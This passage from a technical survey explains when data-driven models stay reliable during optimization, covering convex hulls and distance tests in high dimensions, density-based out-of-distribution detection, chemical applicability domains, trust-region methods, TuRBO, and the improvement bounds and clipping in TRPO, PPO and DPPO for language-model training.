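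The method found the hole in both datasets that had one and the gap in both datasets that had two clusters. But it could not distinguish the banana from an oval or a box, because the banana's dent is neither a hole nor a gap. Schweidtmann and colleagues recommend the SVM when the analysis finds a hole or separate clusters, and the hull otherwise. Someone following that rule would have used the hull for the banana and the first box, two of the three worst cases. They acknowledge that the analysis identifies only some cases where the hull is unsuitable.

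The SVM also makes the optimization harder. In the usual formulation, which treats every intermediate quantity as a separate variable, the solvers took minutes, and some cases reached the 1,000-second time limit. After the researchers eliminated these variables by substitution, their own solver took less than a second with the SVM and about a tenth of a second or less with the hull.

The researchers also applied the method to a refinery unit that removes sulfur from waste gas. The networks had 20 inputs (five gas and air flows, each at four points in time) and were trained on about 9,000 records. Persistent homology showed several holes and a separate cluster in the data, so the convex hull would have been a poor choice. The search returned a setting for the air flow within a third of a second, but without a physical model of the plant, the researchers could not tell how well it would have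 worked.

### Why many inputs make this harder

Suppose the data fill a ball that just touches every side of the box formed by the inputs' separate ranges. With two inputs, the ball is a disk and fills 79% of the square. With three it fills 52% of the box, with ten about 0.25%, and with twenty about 0.0000025%. So with many inputs, nearly every point that passes a range test lies outside the data.

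Most of the volume of a ten-dimensional box is in its corners, outside the largest ball that fits inside the box. The box has 1,024 corners, each √10, or about 3.2, times as far from the center as the middle of a side. If the model is linear and all ten inputs matter equally, the optimizer picks a corner, where the predicted improvement over the center is about 3.2 times the largest available inside the ball.

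The convex hull has the opposite problem. When there are many inputs, it can exclude nearly all new points, even those drawn from the same distribution as the data. With 100 independent inputs, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a new point typically lies about √100 = 10 from the mean. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of data points, so the new point can be inside only if at least one data point lies as far out in the same direction. Along any fixed line through the mean, the data points have a standard deviation of 1, so each has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ of lying more than 10 out in that direction. Even a trillion data points would almost certainly include none that far out. With two inputs, the typical distance is only 1.4, and about 8% of the data lie beyond it in any given direction.

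Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new points in machine learning normally fall outside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem for data spread evenly through a ball. With d inputs, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d data points, which is 11 trillion for d = 100. The same problem can arise when the data lie on a thin curve, because a curve that bends through all 100 dimensions has a 100-dimensional hull.

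Balestriero and colleagues found the same thing in photographs. They used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, to turn each image into 512 numbers, and picked some of these numbers at random. With 10 of them, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did. Since networks still classify images outside the hull well, the researchers conclude that being inside the hull does not predict accuracy. The hull is also too large in one respect, because it includes the average of any two training photographs, a double exposure that may not resemble any photograph in the collection.

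A yes-or-no test of the hull also ignores how far a point lies from it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) confirms that test images fall outside the hull, but finds them much closer to it than random data. However, ordinary distance becomes less useful as inputs are added. With 1,000 independent standard normal inputs, the distance between two random points averages about 45 with a standard deviation of only 1, so a point's nearest and farthest neighbors are almost equally far away. The problem is less severe with real inputs because they usually depend on each other.

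One answer is to measure the distance in a smaller set of features that a network has learned. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small color photographs. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last layer before each network's answer as far as possible without losing accuracy, which left four to eight numbers. In that smaller space, the great majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images.

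With 16 numbers per image, only about half the images were inside the hull, which let him compare the hull with distance. An image close to a training image was likely to be classified correctly even outside the hull, and one far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified even inside it. Distance to the nearest training image was the better predictor by a wide margin, except in some tests of the weakest networks. Both papers give reasons to use distance rather than the hull, although they disagree about whether networks extrapolate. That disagreement depends on the choice of features, since the same point can be inside the hull in one set of features and outside it in another.

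Learned features create a new problem because a network keeps only the differences that help with its own task, so inputs that differ in other ways can have similar features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. Training did not require the network to separate dogs from cats, and their features overlapped. Mahalanobis distance in those features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Larger networks with more training data do better, but even the largest one tested left an error of more than 5% on a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs, and no test based on its features could remove that error.

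### Density models and unfamiliar images

A neural network can also learn the density of complicated data such as images. A flow model, for example, uses a series of reversible steps to turn the data into a simple bell-shaped distribution, so one can calculate the density at any point exactly. Researchers widely expected such models to give low densities to images unlike those in training.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher density to unfamiliar data than to data like its training set. They trained a flow model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower number means a higher density. Because each image has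 3,072 values, a typical house number had a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as a typical photograph from the familiar set. Two other kinds of model gave the same result. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave them the higher density, as it should.

Part of the explanation is that house numbers are simpler images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images always got the highest densities and complex ones tended to get the lowest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula from earlier work to show how this can happen. If P is the familiar distribution, Q the foreign one and M the model, then

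average log density of P − average log density of Q = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P),

where the densities are those of the model and H is entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is. If Q is much less varied than P, the result can be negative even for a perfect model.

For instance, suppose 1,000 independent normal inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in the familiar data and 0.5 in the foreign data. For a perfect model the formula gives 318 − 0 − 693 = −375, so the foreign points have a much higher log density. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, because familiar points lie about 32 from the mean and foreign points about 16, with very little variation in either group. The density is highest at the mean, where there are practically no data. One remedy is therefore to reject points whose density is unusually high or unusually low.

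Density also depends on how an analyst expresses the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) therefore argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model may fail to identify unusual points. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that no value is more unusual than another. If the analyst records x² instead, the same data are nine times as dense at x = 0.1 as at x = 0.9.

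Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, still found this failure when they applied a diffusion model, a newer kind of image model, to pixels. When they modeled the density of learned features instead, the AUROC reached 0.95 with the best network. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of test. The same density method scored 0.64 with features from another network. In detecting tumors in tissue images, it scored 0.89 with a network trained on such images and 0.61 with one trained on ordinary photographs.

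This failure is rare in tabular data. Across the 47 tables tested by Kim, Phee and Yoon, a flow model had the highest average score of 14 methods, at 0.86. They attribute the difference from images to tables having fewer and less correlated inputs. Their definition counts a failure only if most other methods do clearly better, so it leaves out tables on which nearly every method does badly. The result is still encouraging for engineering models with a few dozen inputs, because their data resemble these tables more than photographs.

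Kim and Yoon also corrected the ranking for images by adding noise to each image before calculating its density. They added more noise to images that were less similar to the training images in learned features. The method worked about as well when they replaced each image with pure noise of the same strength. In that version, the calculated density depends on the image only through its similarity to the training data, so the method is in effect a nearest-neighbor test.

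Researchers disagree about whether a better density model is also a better test of whether a point lies within the data. Ding and colleagues found that more accurate density estimates of learned features were associated with better detection of points outside the data. Li and colleagues used features from a different network and a simpler density model, and detection improved as they made the fit worse. They argue that density alone can't show whether a point comes from another source, because that also depends on what the other source produces. Optimization requires the model being optimized to be accurate at the point, and neither group measured that accuracy.

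### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have had to deal with this question because of regulation. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from numbers that describe its structure. In November 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles for such models. A model should have a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of its fit and predictive power, and, if possible, a mechanistic explanation. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, in force since 2007, lets companies use predictions when they have too few experimental data, provided they can justify the model's validity.

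The principles require a domain, but there is no agreed way to define one. Sahigara and colleagues therefore compared definitions on two existing models of how strongly a chemical builds up in living things. Each model used five descriptors and 378 training chemicals. One test set contained 95 chemicals set aside at random from the original data, and the other contained 108 from a different source.

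The table shows the results for one of the models. Q² measures accuracy on the chemicals that each test accepts. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the training data's average.

| Test | Rejected, of 95 similar chemicals | Q² of the rest | Rejected, of 108 other chemicals | Q² of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Range of each descriptor | 0 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.68 |
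| Ranges after rotating the axes | 2 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 0.79 | 31 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the mean | 6 | 0.79 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Distance to five nearest chemicals | 8 | 0.80 | 13 | 0.75 |
| Density | 29 | 0.83 | 46 | 0.77 |

Even with only five descriptors, the hull excluded almost a quarter of the chemicals from the same source as the training data, and the model predicted the excluded chemicals slightly better than those inside. The model was much less accurate on chemicals from other sources, and most tests removed some of its worst predictions there. The nearest-neighbor test gave most of the density test's improvement while rejecting 13 chemicals instead of 46. With the second model, however, the nearest-neighbor test raised Q² only from 0.63 to 0.66, while the density test raised it to 0.81 by rejecting 47 chemicals.

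The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of test. With the nearest-neighbor distance, the first model's domain excluded between 1 and 31 of the 108 chemicals, depending on which of four rules set the threshold. Sahigara and colleagues found that no single definition of the domain was adequate for every case, and they advise modelers to try all the definitions.

Published models still vary in how well they define their domains. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, a survey of models for chemicals that disturb thyroid hormones, found that 32 of the models, about 37%, had no explicit domain. *SbD4Skin by EosCloud*, which describes models of skin damage, sets one of its limits at the distance from the center of the data to the farthest training chemical. In the comparison by Sahigara and colleagues, that rule rejected none of the 95 similar chemicals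 and at most four of the 108 others. The tests are now easy to run because the free software library described in *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) includes 11 of them.

### Smoothness and missing variables

All of these tests measure where a point lies relative to the data. To get from there to the accuracy of a model requires an assumption about the world. Suppose the true value f changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and the model's prediction f̂ by at most L̂. Then for any data point xᵢ,

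|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ)| + (L + L̂) × distance(x, xᵢ).

The error at a new point is at most the error at a nearby data point plus an amount that grows with the distance between them. An analyst can measure the error at the data point, apart from noise, and can compute L̂ from the model. But L is a property of the real system, and the data give only a lower bound on it, which is the steepest change between two measurements. If the true function jumps between data points, as when a fluid starts to boil or a beam buckles, the prediction can be badly wrong even very close to the data.

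With stronger assumptions, a model can also be reliable outside the data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for certain classes of functions with very many inputs, predictions can stay accurate for a limited distance beyond the sampled region. This result is useful only if there is reason to believe that the real function belongs to one of those classes.

The distance must also include every variable that affects the output. Mirror-image molecules have the same atoms and bonds, so descriptors based only on these put the two forms at a distance of zero. Yet one form of the compound carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. A model using only those descriptors could not predict both smells, however much data it had.

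A related problem arises when a variable stayed constant during data collection. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses the term hyperpolation for predictions at points where such a variable takes a different value. Suppose every experiment took place at 20 °C. If the records include temperature, a range test will reject a point at 60 °C. If they don't, a new point with a familiar pressure and flow will pass every test, whatever the plant's temperature.

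## How does a trust region keep a local model reliable?

The distance tests in the previous section can guarantee accuracy only if someone knows how fast the real system can change. A trust region works without this knowledge. The optimizer takes a short step, measures the actual result, and compares it with the model's prediction to decide how long the next step may be.

Trust regions come from curve fitting. Levenberg, and later Morrison and Marquardt independently, added a damping term to a standard fitting method to stop it from taking huge steps when its equations were nearly unsolvable. Powell, Fletcher and others developed this into a general optimization method. Yuan (2015), in *Recent advances in trust region algorithms*, traces the history and credits a survey by Moré with making the name "trust region" standard. The first book on the subject was *Trust-Region Methods* by Conn,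 Gould and Toint (2000).

### The ratio test

Most of this literature minimizes a cost. To maximize a value f instead, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. At the current point x, build a model m that has the same value and slope as f.
2. Among all steps no longer than the radius Δ, find the step s that raises m the most.
3. Measure f at x + s and divide the actual gain by the predicted one: ρ = [f(x + s) − f(x)] / [m(x + s) − m(x)].
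4. If ρ is below a lower threshold, stay at x and shrink the radius. Otherwise move to x + s, and if ρ also reaches an upper threshold, enlarge the radius.

*Sensitivity of trust-region algorithms to their parameters* (Gould, Orban and colleagues, 2004) gives 0.25 and 0.75 as the usual thresholds, and halving and doubling the radius as the usual changes. The University of Oxford lecture *Trust-region methods for unconstrained optimization* uses thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9. The region may be a ball or a box. In reinforcement learning, it can be the set of policies within a small KL divergence of the current one, which the next section covers.

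Suppose the farmer from the first section starts at x = 3 with a radius of 1. The true gain is 10x − x², and the farmer measures its slope at each point by running small extra trials nearby. At x = 3 the slope is 4, which is less than the slope of 7 for the line through the two original measurements.

| Current x | Slope | Radius | Trial x | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
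| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | accept, double the radius |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | reject, halve the radius |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | accept, keep the radius |

The search stops at x = 5, the true maximum, where the slope is zero. The second trial shows that a trust region includes points where nobody has validated the model. The radius doubled because one step had gone well, but the next step gained nothing. The region's size is a guess that the next measurement may correct.

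The test is also one-sided. If a step gains far more than the model predicted, the algorithm enlarges the region even though the prediction was wrong. In *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the model is meant to find improvements, not to be accurate in general.

The exact thresholds affect the speed of the search much more than its success. Gould and colleagues tried 3,960 combinations of thresholds and factors on 24 test problems, most with about 1,000 variables, and every run converged. The search took an average of 20.6 rounds with the usual values, 47 with the worst combination and 14.75 with the best. The best combination accepted almost any improvement but enlarged the region only if the step achieved at least 99% of the predicted gain, and then by a factor of 3.5. Part of its lead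 is probably luck, since it was chosen from thousands of combinations on only 24 problems.

### Why shrinking the region works

In the fertilizer example, a step of length s from a point with slope g has a predicted gain of gs and an actual gain of gs − s². The ratio of actual to predicted gain is therefore 1 − s/g. As the step gets shorter, the model's error shrinks with the square of s, while the predicted gain shrinks only in proportion to s, so a short enough step always passes the test.

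Gould, in *Trust-region methods for unconstrained optimization*, proves the general version. For a small enough radius,

|ρ − 1| ≤ 2κΔ / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of f at the current point and κ is half the sum of two limits, one on the curvature of f and one on that of the model. As long as the slope isn't zero, repeated shrinking must eventually produce a step that the algorithm accepts. The radius therefore can't dwindle to nothing at a point where improvement is still possible, and while the slope stays above some fixed level, each accepted step gains at least a fixed amount. It follows that either f rises without limit or the slope goes to zero.

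The theorem requires f to be smooth and the curvature of both f and the model to stay bounded. Each step must raise the model's value at least as much as the best step straight uphill within the region. Most importantly, the model must match the value and slope of f at the center of the region, though it need not match f anywhere else.

A slope with the wrong sign can keep the method from making progress. If the farmer's model had a slope of −1 at x = 3, it would predict a gain from using less fertilizer. A step down of length r would have a predicted gain of r and an actual loss of 4r + r², for a ratio of −4 − r. This is negative for every r, so the farmer would reject every step and keep shrinking the radius without ever leaving x = 3. A slope with the right sign but the wrong size does less harm. With the original slope of 7, the ratio is (4 − s)/7, so the farmer would accept steps of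 up to 2.25 but never enlarge the region. Alexandrov and colleagues note that the theory allows slopes of limited accuracy.

The guarantee also depends on measuring f at every trial point, because the actual gain is the numerator of the ratio. Engineers had long used "move limits", which also cap the length of a step, but they set and changed these limits by intuition. Alexandrov and colleagues knew of no proof that a search using limits set this way converges. They add that most earlier analyses in structural design dealt with whether a search would find the best design under the approximation, which may not be the best under the more accurate model.

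### Cheap and expensive simulations

The models in classical trust-region methods are almost always quadratic. Alexandrov, a researcher at NASA, and her colleagues pointed out that any cheap simulation will do if someone first corrects it to match the expensive one in value and slope. To make the correction, they divide the expensive result f by the cheap result c at the current design x₀, and call the ratio β. They also compute the slope of β, and then multiply the cheap simulation by the resulting straight line:

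m(x) = [β(x₀) + β′(x₀)(x − x₀)] c(x).

If the cheap model is the farmer's old line 7x, then β has value 1 and slope −1/7 at x = 3, so the corrected model is 7x[1 − (x − 3)/7] = 10x − x², the true curve. Measurements at a single point recover the whole curve only because β happens to be an exact straight line here. In general, the corrected model is certain to match the true curve only in value and slope at x₀, so the trust region limits how far from x₀ the optimizer can move while relying on it.

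Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues (2000) deliberately chose a hard case in *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization*. They minimized the drag of a wing section with a flap at three-quarters of the speed of sound, by changing its angle and the height of the flap. The slower simulation included the viscosity of air and took about 21 minutes per design, plus 21 to 42 minutes for the slopes. The faster one ignored viscosity and took 23 seconds, plus a minute or two for the slopes. Viscosity matters so much in this problem that the faster simulation was wrong even about which changes would reduce drag.

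After the correction at the starting design, the fast simulation gave the right search direction. The search needed three evaluations of the slow simulation and about 2.4 hours, compared with 14 evaluations and about 12 hours for a standard optimizer that used only the slow simulation. Drag fell by about 13%. The example is small, with only two variables, and the researchers were at first surprised by how well the correction worked. In earlier tests with coarse and fine versions of the same simulation, the method reduced computation about threefold. At worst, the search has to return to the slow simulation after every step, which makes it an ordinary optimization.

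All of these tests use the high-fidelity simulation in place of reality. The ratio test can detect where the low-fidelity model disagrees with that simulation, but not errors that both share. Confidence that the final design would work as a real wing therefore depends on how well the high-fidelity simulation has been validated.

### Trust regions with many inputs

Engineers often use Bayesian optimization when they can't compute gradients and each evaluation is slow or expensive. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that gives each point a predicted value and an uncertainty. The model treats nearby points as having similar values, and a parameter called the lengthscale sets how far that similarity extends. The optimizer tries points where the predicted value is good or the uncertainty is high. With dozens of inputs, nearly every point is far from all the data, so uncertainty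 is high almost everywhere, and the optimizer uses most of its evaluations exploring and makes little progress.

*Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) introduces TuRBO, short for trust region Bayesian optimization, which restricts the search to a box around the best point so far. Every input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the box starts with a side of 0.8. To choose a trial point, TuRBO draws a random function consistent with the data and picks that function's best point in the box. The sides double after three improvements in a row and halve after a run of failures. Once they are shorter than 1/128, TuRBO discards the region and starts a new one. With 60 inputs, the first box covers at most 0.8⁶⁰ of the space, or about 0.00015%, and a single halving reduces that fraction to about 10⁻²⁴.

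TuRBO checks only whether a trial beat the best earlier result, not how well the model predicted the trial's result. It also has no slope for its model to match, so the classical theorem doesn't cover it. The evidence for it is mainly experimental. On a robot-pushing task with 14 inputs, TuRBO reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 trials, while an earlier Bayesian method had reached 8.3 after 30,000. It also found the best solutions on a test function with 200 inputs, where methods with a single global model hardly improved. On a rover path-planning task with 60 inputs, TuRBO's own calculations for 20,000 trials took 22 minutes, while those of a similar method with a global model took three hours.

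Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether local models are more accurate than a global one. They placed 20 small boxes in the robot problem's input space, collected 200 points in each, and fitted one model per box and one global model to all 4,000 points. The local models predicted new points better in all 50 repetitions, although each was fitted to only a twentieth of the data. The function varied much more in some boxes than in others, and the global model was limited to one compromise setting for all of them.

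*Scalable neural network-based blackbox optimization* (2025) still describes TuRBO as state of the art. But *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang and Paulson, 2026) shows that a small region doesn't make every model reliable. The typical distance between two random points in a box with side L and D inputs grows in proportion to L√D. With 100 inputs and a side of 0.8, it is about 3.3. If the lengthscale is 0.5, the model assumes a correlation of less than 0.0001 between two points that far apart, so a measurement at one gives the model almost no information about the other. When the side shrinks to 0.1, the typical distance is only 0.4, and the same lengthscale can make the model too smooth to capture local detail.

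TuRBO refits its lengthscales as data arrive, but the fit is unstable when it must estimate a separate lengthscale for each of 100 inputs from few measurements. Tang and Paulson therefore steer the lengthscales toward values proportional to L√D, where L is the side length of the box and D is the number of inputs. Their method, AdaScale-TuRBO, outperformed TuRBO on three test functions with 50 and 100 inputs and on the rover task. A version that adjusted for the number of inputs but not for the size of the box did about as well as TuRBO, so the model needs to adjust as the box changes size.

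Another weakness is that TuRBO discards a local model when its region closes. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) combines trust regions with a shared model that merges the predictions of many small Gaussian processes.

### Local optima and bad trials

The classical theorem guarantees only that the search converges to a point with zero slope. If the farmer's gain had a second, higher peak at x = 11, the search would still stop at 5, because every short step from there lowers the gain. TuRBO has the same problem. When Eriksson and colleagues fitted 12 parameters of a cosmological simulation to data, a single region sometimes ended at a bad local optimum, and using five regions at once worked best. On the rover task, 50 separate runs ended at widely separated solutions of varying quality. Restarts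 raise the chance of finding a better peak, but they don't prove that the best peak found is the highest.

A more serious limit is that the algorithm can detect a bad step only by taking it. Suppose the farmer had begun at x = 3 with a radius of 9. The first trial would have been x = 12, with a predicted gain of 36 and an actual result of −24, which is 45 worse than before. The algorithm would have rejected that point, halved the radius and rejected x = 7.5, then halved it again and accepted x = 5.25, very close to the best value. Mathematically this is a success, because the badly chosen radius added only two trials, but the farmer has still lost a season's income.

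In a simulation, a bad trial wastes only computing time. Eriksson and colleagues used TuRBO to tune the controller of a simulated lunar lander, where a crash only lowered the score, and it found better settings than the hand-designed ones. The operator of a nuclear reactor can't exceed the critical heat flux even once to compute the ratio of actual to predicted improvement. A smaller starting radius makes a disaster less likely, but doesn't rule one out if the real system changes abruptly nearby. To exclude bad trials in advance, a method needs an assumption that trust regions don't make, such as a known limit on how fast the system can change. A later section describes methods that use such assumptions to widen the region.

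## What does a KL limit on policy updates guarantee?

The method in the previous section checks each step by evaluating the new point. In reinforcement learning, the new point is a policy, and evaluating it takes many runs because outcomes vary by chance. Researchers therefore looked for a limit on step size that would guarantee improvement in advance, using only data from the current policy.

### Old data and new situations

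In 2002, Kakade and Langford proved an exact formula for the value of a new policy π′ in terms of an old policy π:

η(π′) = η(π) + Σ ρ_π′(s) Σ π′(a|s) A_π(s, a),

where the sums run over all situations s and all actions a. Here η is the expected total reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The number γ, called the discount, is slightly below 1. The visit count ρ_π′(s) is the expected number of times the new policy reaches situation s, with later visits discounted in the same way. The advantage A_π(s, a) is the extra reward from taking action a once in situation s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout.

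Records of the old policy are enough to estimate the advantages. They are also enough to estimate the inner sum, if each recorded action counts π′(a|s)/π(a|s) times, so that actions the new policy favors weigh more. But the records don't show how often the new policy will reach each situation. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore work with a surrogate, L, that uses the old policy's visit counts:

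L(π′) = η(π) + Σ ρ_π(s) Σ π′(a|s) A_π(s, a).

At the old policy, L has the same value and slope as η, so it is accurate for small enough changes.

For larger policy changes, the surrogate can be badly wrong. Suppose an automatic delivery van takes the main road on 99% of trips and an icy shortcut on 1%, and always drives slowly. A slow trip is worth 10 on the main road and 12 on the shortcut. A fast trip is worth 11 on the main road and −50 on the shortcut. The van's controller can't detect which surface it is on, so any change in speed applies to both. An update then raises the probability of taking the shortcut by D, and the probability of driving fast from 0 to D. The surrogate predicts a gain of 2D + 0.99D − 0.62D = 2.37D. The 0.62D is the loss from driving fast on ice, calculated at the old rate of one shortcut trip in 100. The actual gain is 2.37D − 63D², because the van now takes the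 shortcut more often.

With D = 0.01, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.024 and the actual gain is 0.017. With D = 0.1, it predicts a gain of 0.24, but the van loses 0.39. The change helps only if D is below about 0.038.

### The improvement bound

Schulman and colleagues proved that the error is never worse than a quadratic penalty of this kind:

η(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγD² / (1 − γ)².

Here D is the largest total variation between the two policies in any situation, and ε is the largest advantage in absolute value.

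The penalty is proportional to D² because it multiplies two bounds that are each proportional to D. First, in any situation, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2εD in size, because the old policy's average advantage is zero and the two policies differ by only D. Second, we can pair runs of the two policies so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − D at each step, which means the paired runs have separated after t steps with probability at most tD. The surrogate's error at step t is therefore at most 4εtD², and the discounted sum of this bound over all steps gives the penalty.

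The bound permits only small steps. If γ = 0.99 and advantages lie between −1 and 1, the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the surrogate gain is at most 100 × 2D = 200D. The penalty is 39,600D². The bound can therefore guarantee improvement only if D is below 200/39,600, or about 0.005, and the largest gain it can guarantee in one step is about 0.25.

Practical algorithms limit the KL divergence, often to about 0.01. Since total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, this limit allows D to reach 0.07, which is about 14 times too large. At that distance, the surrogate gain is at most 14, while the penalty is 198. Keeping D below 0.005 would require a KL limit of about 0.00005.

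Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced one of the two factors of D with an average over the situations the old policy visits, which is closer to what algorithms can measure. They also proved a limit on the damage from a step that maximizes the surrogate under an average KL limit of δ. The loss is at most

√(2δ) γε′ / (1 − γ)²,

where ε′ is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any situation, in absolute value. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1,400ε′. But Kakade and Langford's formula already rules out a loss of more than 100ε′, since the visits add up to 100. So at these settings the guarantee adds nothing.

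Achiam and colleagues designed their method for robots that must keep some cost, such as damage to their surroundings, below a limit during training. The same expression bounds how far the expected cost can exceed that limit, so this bound is equally uninformative. Still, in their simulations the method trained walking robots while mostly respecting such limits. The bounds have to hold even in the worst possible environment, and most environments are not that bad.

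Both groups acknowledge that the steps their theorems justify are too small to be useful. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the practical algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, therefore drops the penalty. At each round it collects data with the current policy, estimates the surrogate, and maximizes it subject to

average KL(old policy ‖ new policy) ≤ δ.

The theorem needs exact advantages and a limit on the divergence in every situation, whereas TRPO estimates advantages from samples and limits only the average divergence. A policy can meet the average limit and still change completely in a situation that the old policy seldom reached, such as the icy shortcut. TRPO's limit is also not a support constraint, because it measures the divergence from old to new, which stays finite even if the new policy adds an action that the old one never took. Achiam and colleagues measure the divergence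 from new to old, so their limit is a support constraint.

Despite these departures from the theory, TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk and to play Atari games from screen images, and performance tended to improve steadily from round to round. These results are the main evidence that steps of practical size work.

### Clipping

TRPO requires information about the curvature of the KL divergence, which is expensive to compute for large networks. In 2017, Schulman and other colleagues published a simpler method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which became the standard for training language models. For each recorded action, let r = π′(a|s)/π(a|s). PPO maximizes the average of

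min( rA, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) A ),

where A is the estimated advantage, c is typically 0.2, and the clip function replaces any r outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of that range. If an action has an advantage of 1, raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises its term from 1 to 1.2, and raising r further adds nothing.

Clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't prevent it. A policy with r = 5 scores the same on this action as one with r = 1.2. Because all actions share the network's parameters, an update meant for one action can push another far outside the range, and the objective then does nothing to bring it back. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* that the clipped objective doesn't define a formal trust region, and that a policy can move arbitrarily far past the clipping range. Lian (2025), in *Comparative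 Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, summarizes an earlier study that reached the same conclusion. That study also found that steps raising PPO's surrogate often lowered the true reward, though both PPO and TRPO still raised the reward over a full training run.

Tan and colleagues cite a proof that PPO's clipping fits a general framework with guarantees of steady improvement and convergence. But their own experiments suggest that PPO's step length is not always the best one. They tuned a PPO baseline with 600 trials per task, then multiplied each finished update by a constant. The best constants improved results by 5–10% on two of three groups of tasks.

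### Language models and rare tokens

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer, and there is no discount. This means γ = 1, which makes the penalty in the bound above infinite.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for answers of at most T tokens:

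J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L′ − 2ξT(T − 1)D²,

where J is the expected reward, L′ is the surrogate gain, ξ is the largest reward in absolute value, and D is again the largest total variation in any situation. The surrogate gain is at most 2ξTD, so the bound can guarantee improvement only if D is below 1/(T − 1). For an answer of 1,000 tokens that is 0.001. In the largest experiments by Qi and colleagues, answers could run to 16,384 tokens, which lowers the limit to 0.00006.

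They also derived a bound whose penalty, 4ξD̄, grows more slowly with answer length. Here D̄ is the expected sum of the total variations over all tokens of an answer. But the surrogate gain is at most 2ξD̄, half the penalty, so this bound can limit a loss but can't guarantee a gain.

The theory therefore gives a reason to limit total variation or KL divergence, but it doesn't give a usable value for the limit. PPO controls neither quantity and instead clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Qi and colleagues compare a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a common one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The rare token's ratio is 100, far outside PPO's clipping range, although only about 0.01 of probability has moved. The common token's change moves 0.19 of probability, yet its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the range. If clipping kept every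 ratio at or below 1.2, the rare token would need 26 rounds of fresh data to reach 0.01.

Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) ignores a token's contribution to an update only if the update would move the token's probability farther from its old value and the policy has already moved more than a set amount. Computing the full divergence over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens would take too much memory, so DPPO uses only the change in the probability of the token the model produced and treats all other tokens as one group. This underestimates the true divergence if probability moves among the other tokens, but a version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

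The table shows how far each rule lets a token's probability change before it stops encouraging further change.

| Rule | Rare token, starting at 0.0001 | Common token, starting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | up to 0.00012 | down to 0.79 |
| DPPO, total variation 0.15 | up to 0.15 | down to 0.84 |
| DPPO, total variation 0.2 | up to 0.20 | down to 0.79 |
| DPPO, KL divergence 0.05 | up to 0.05 | down to 0.92 |

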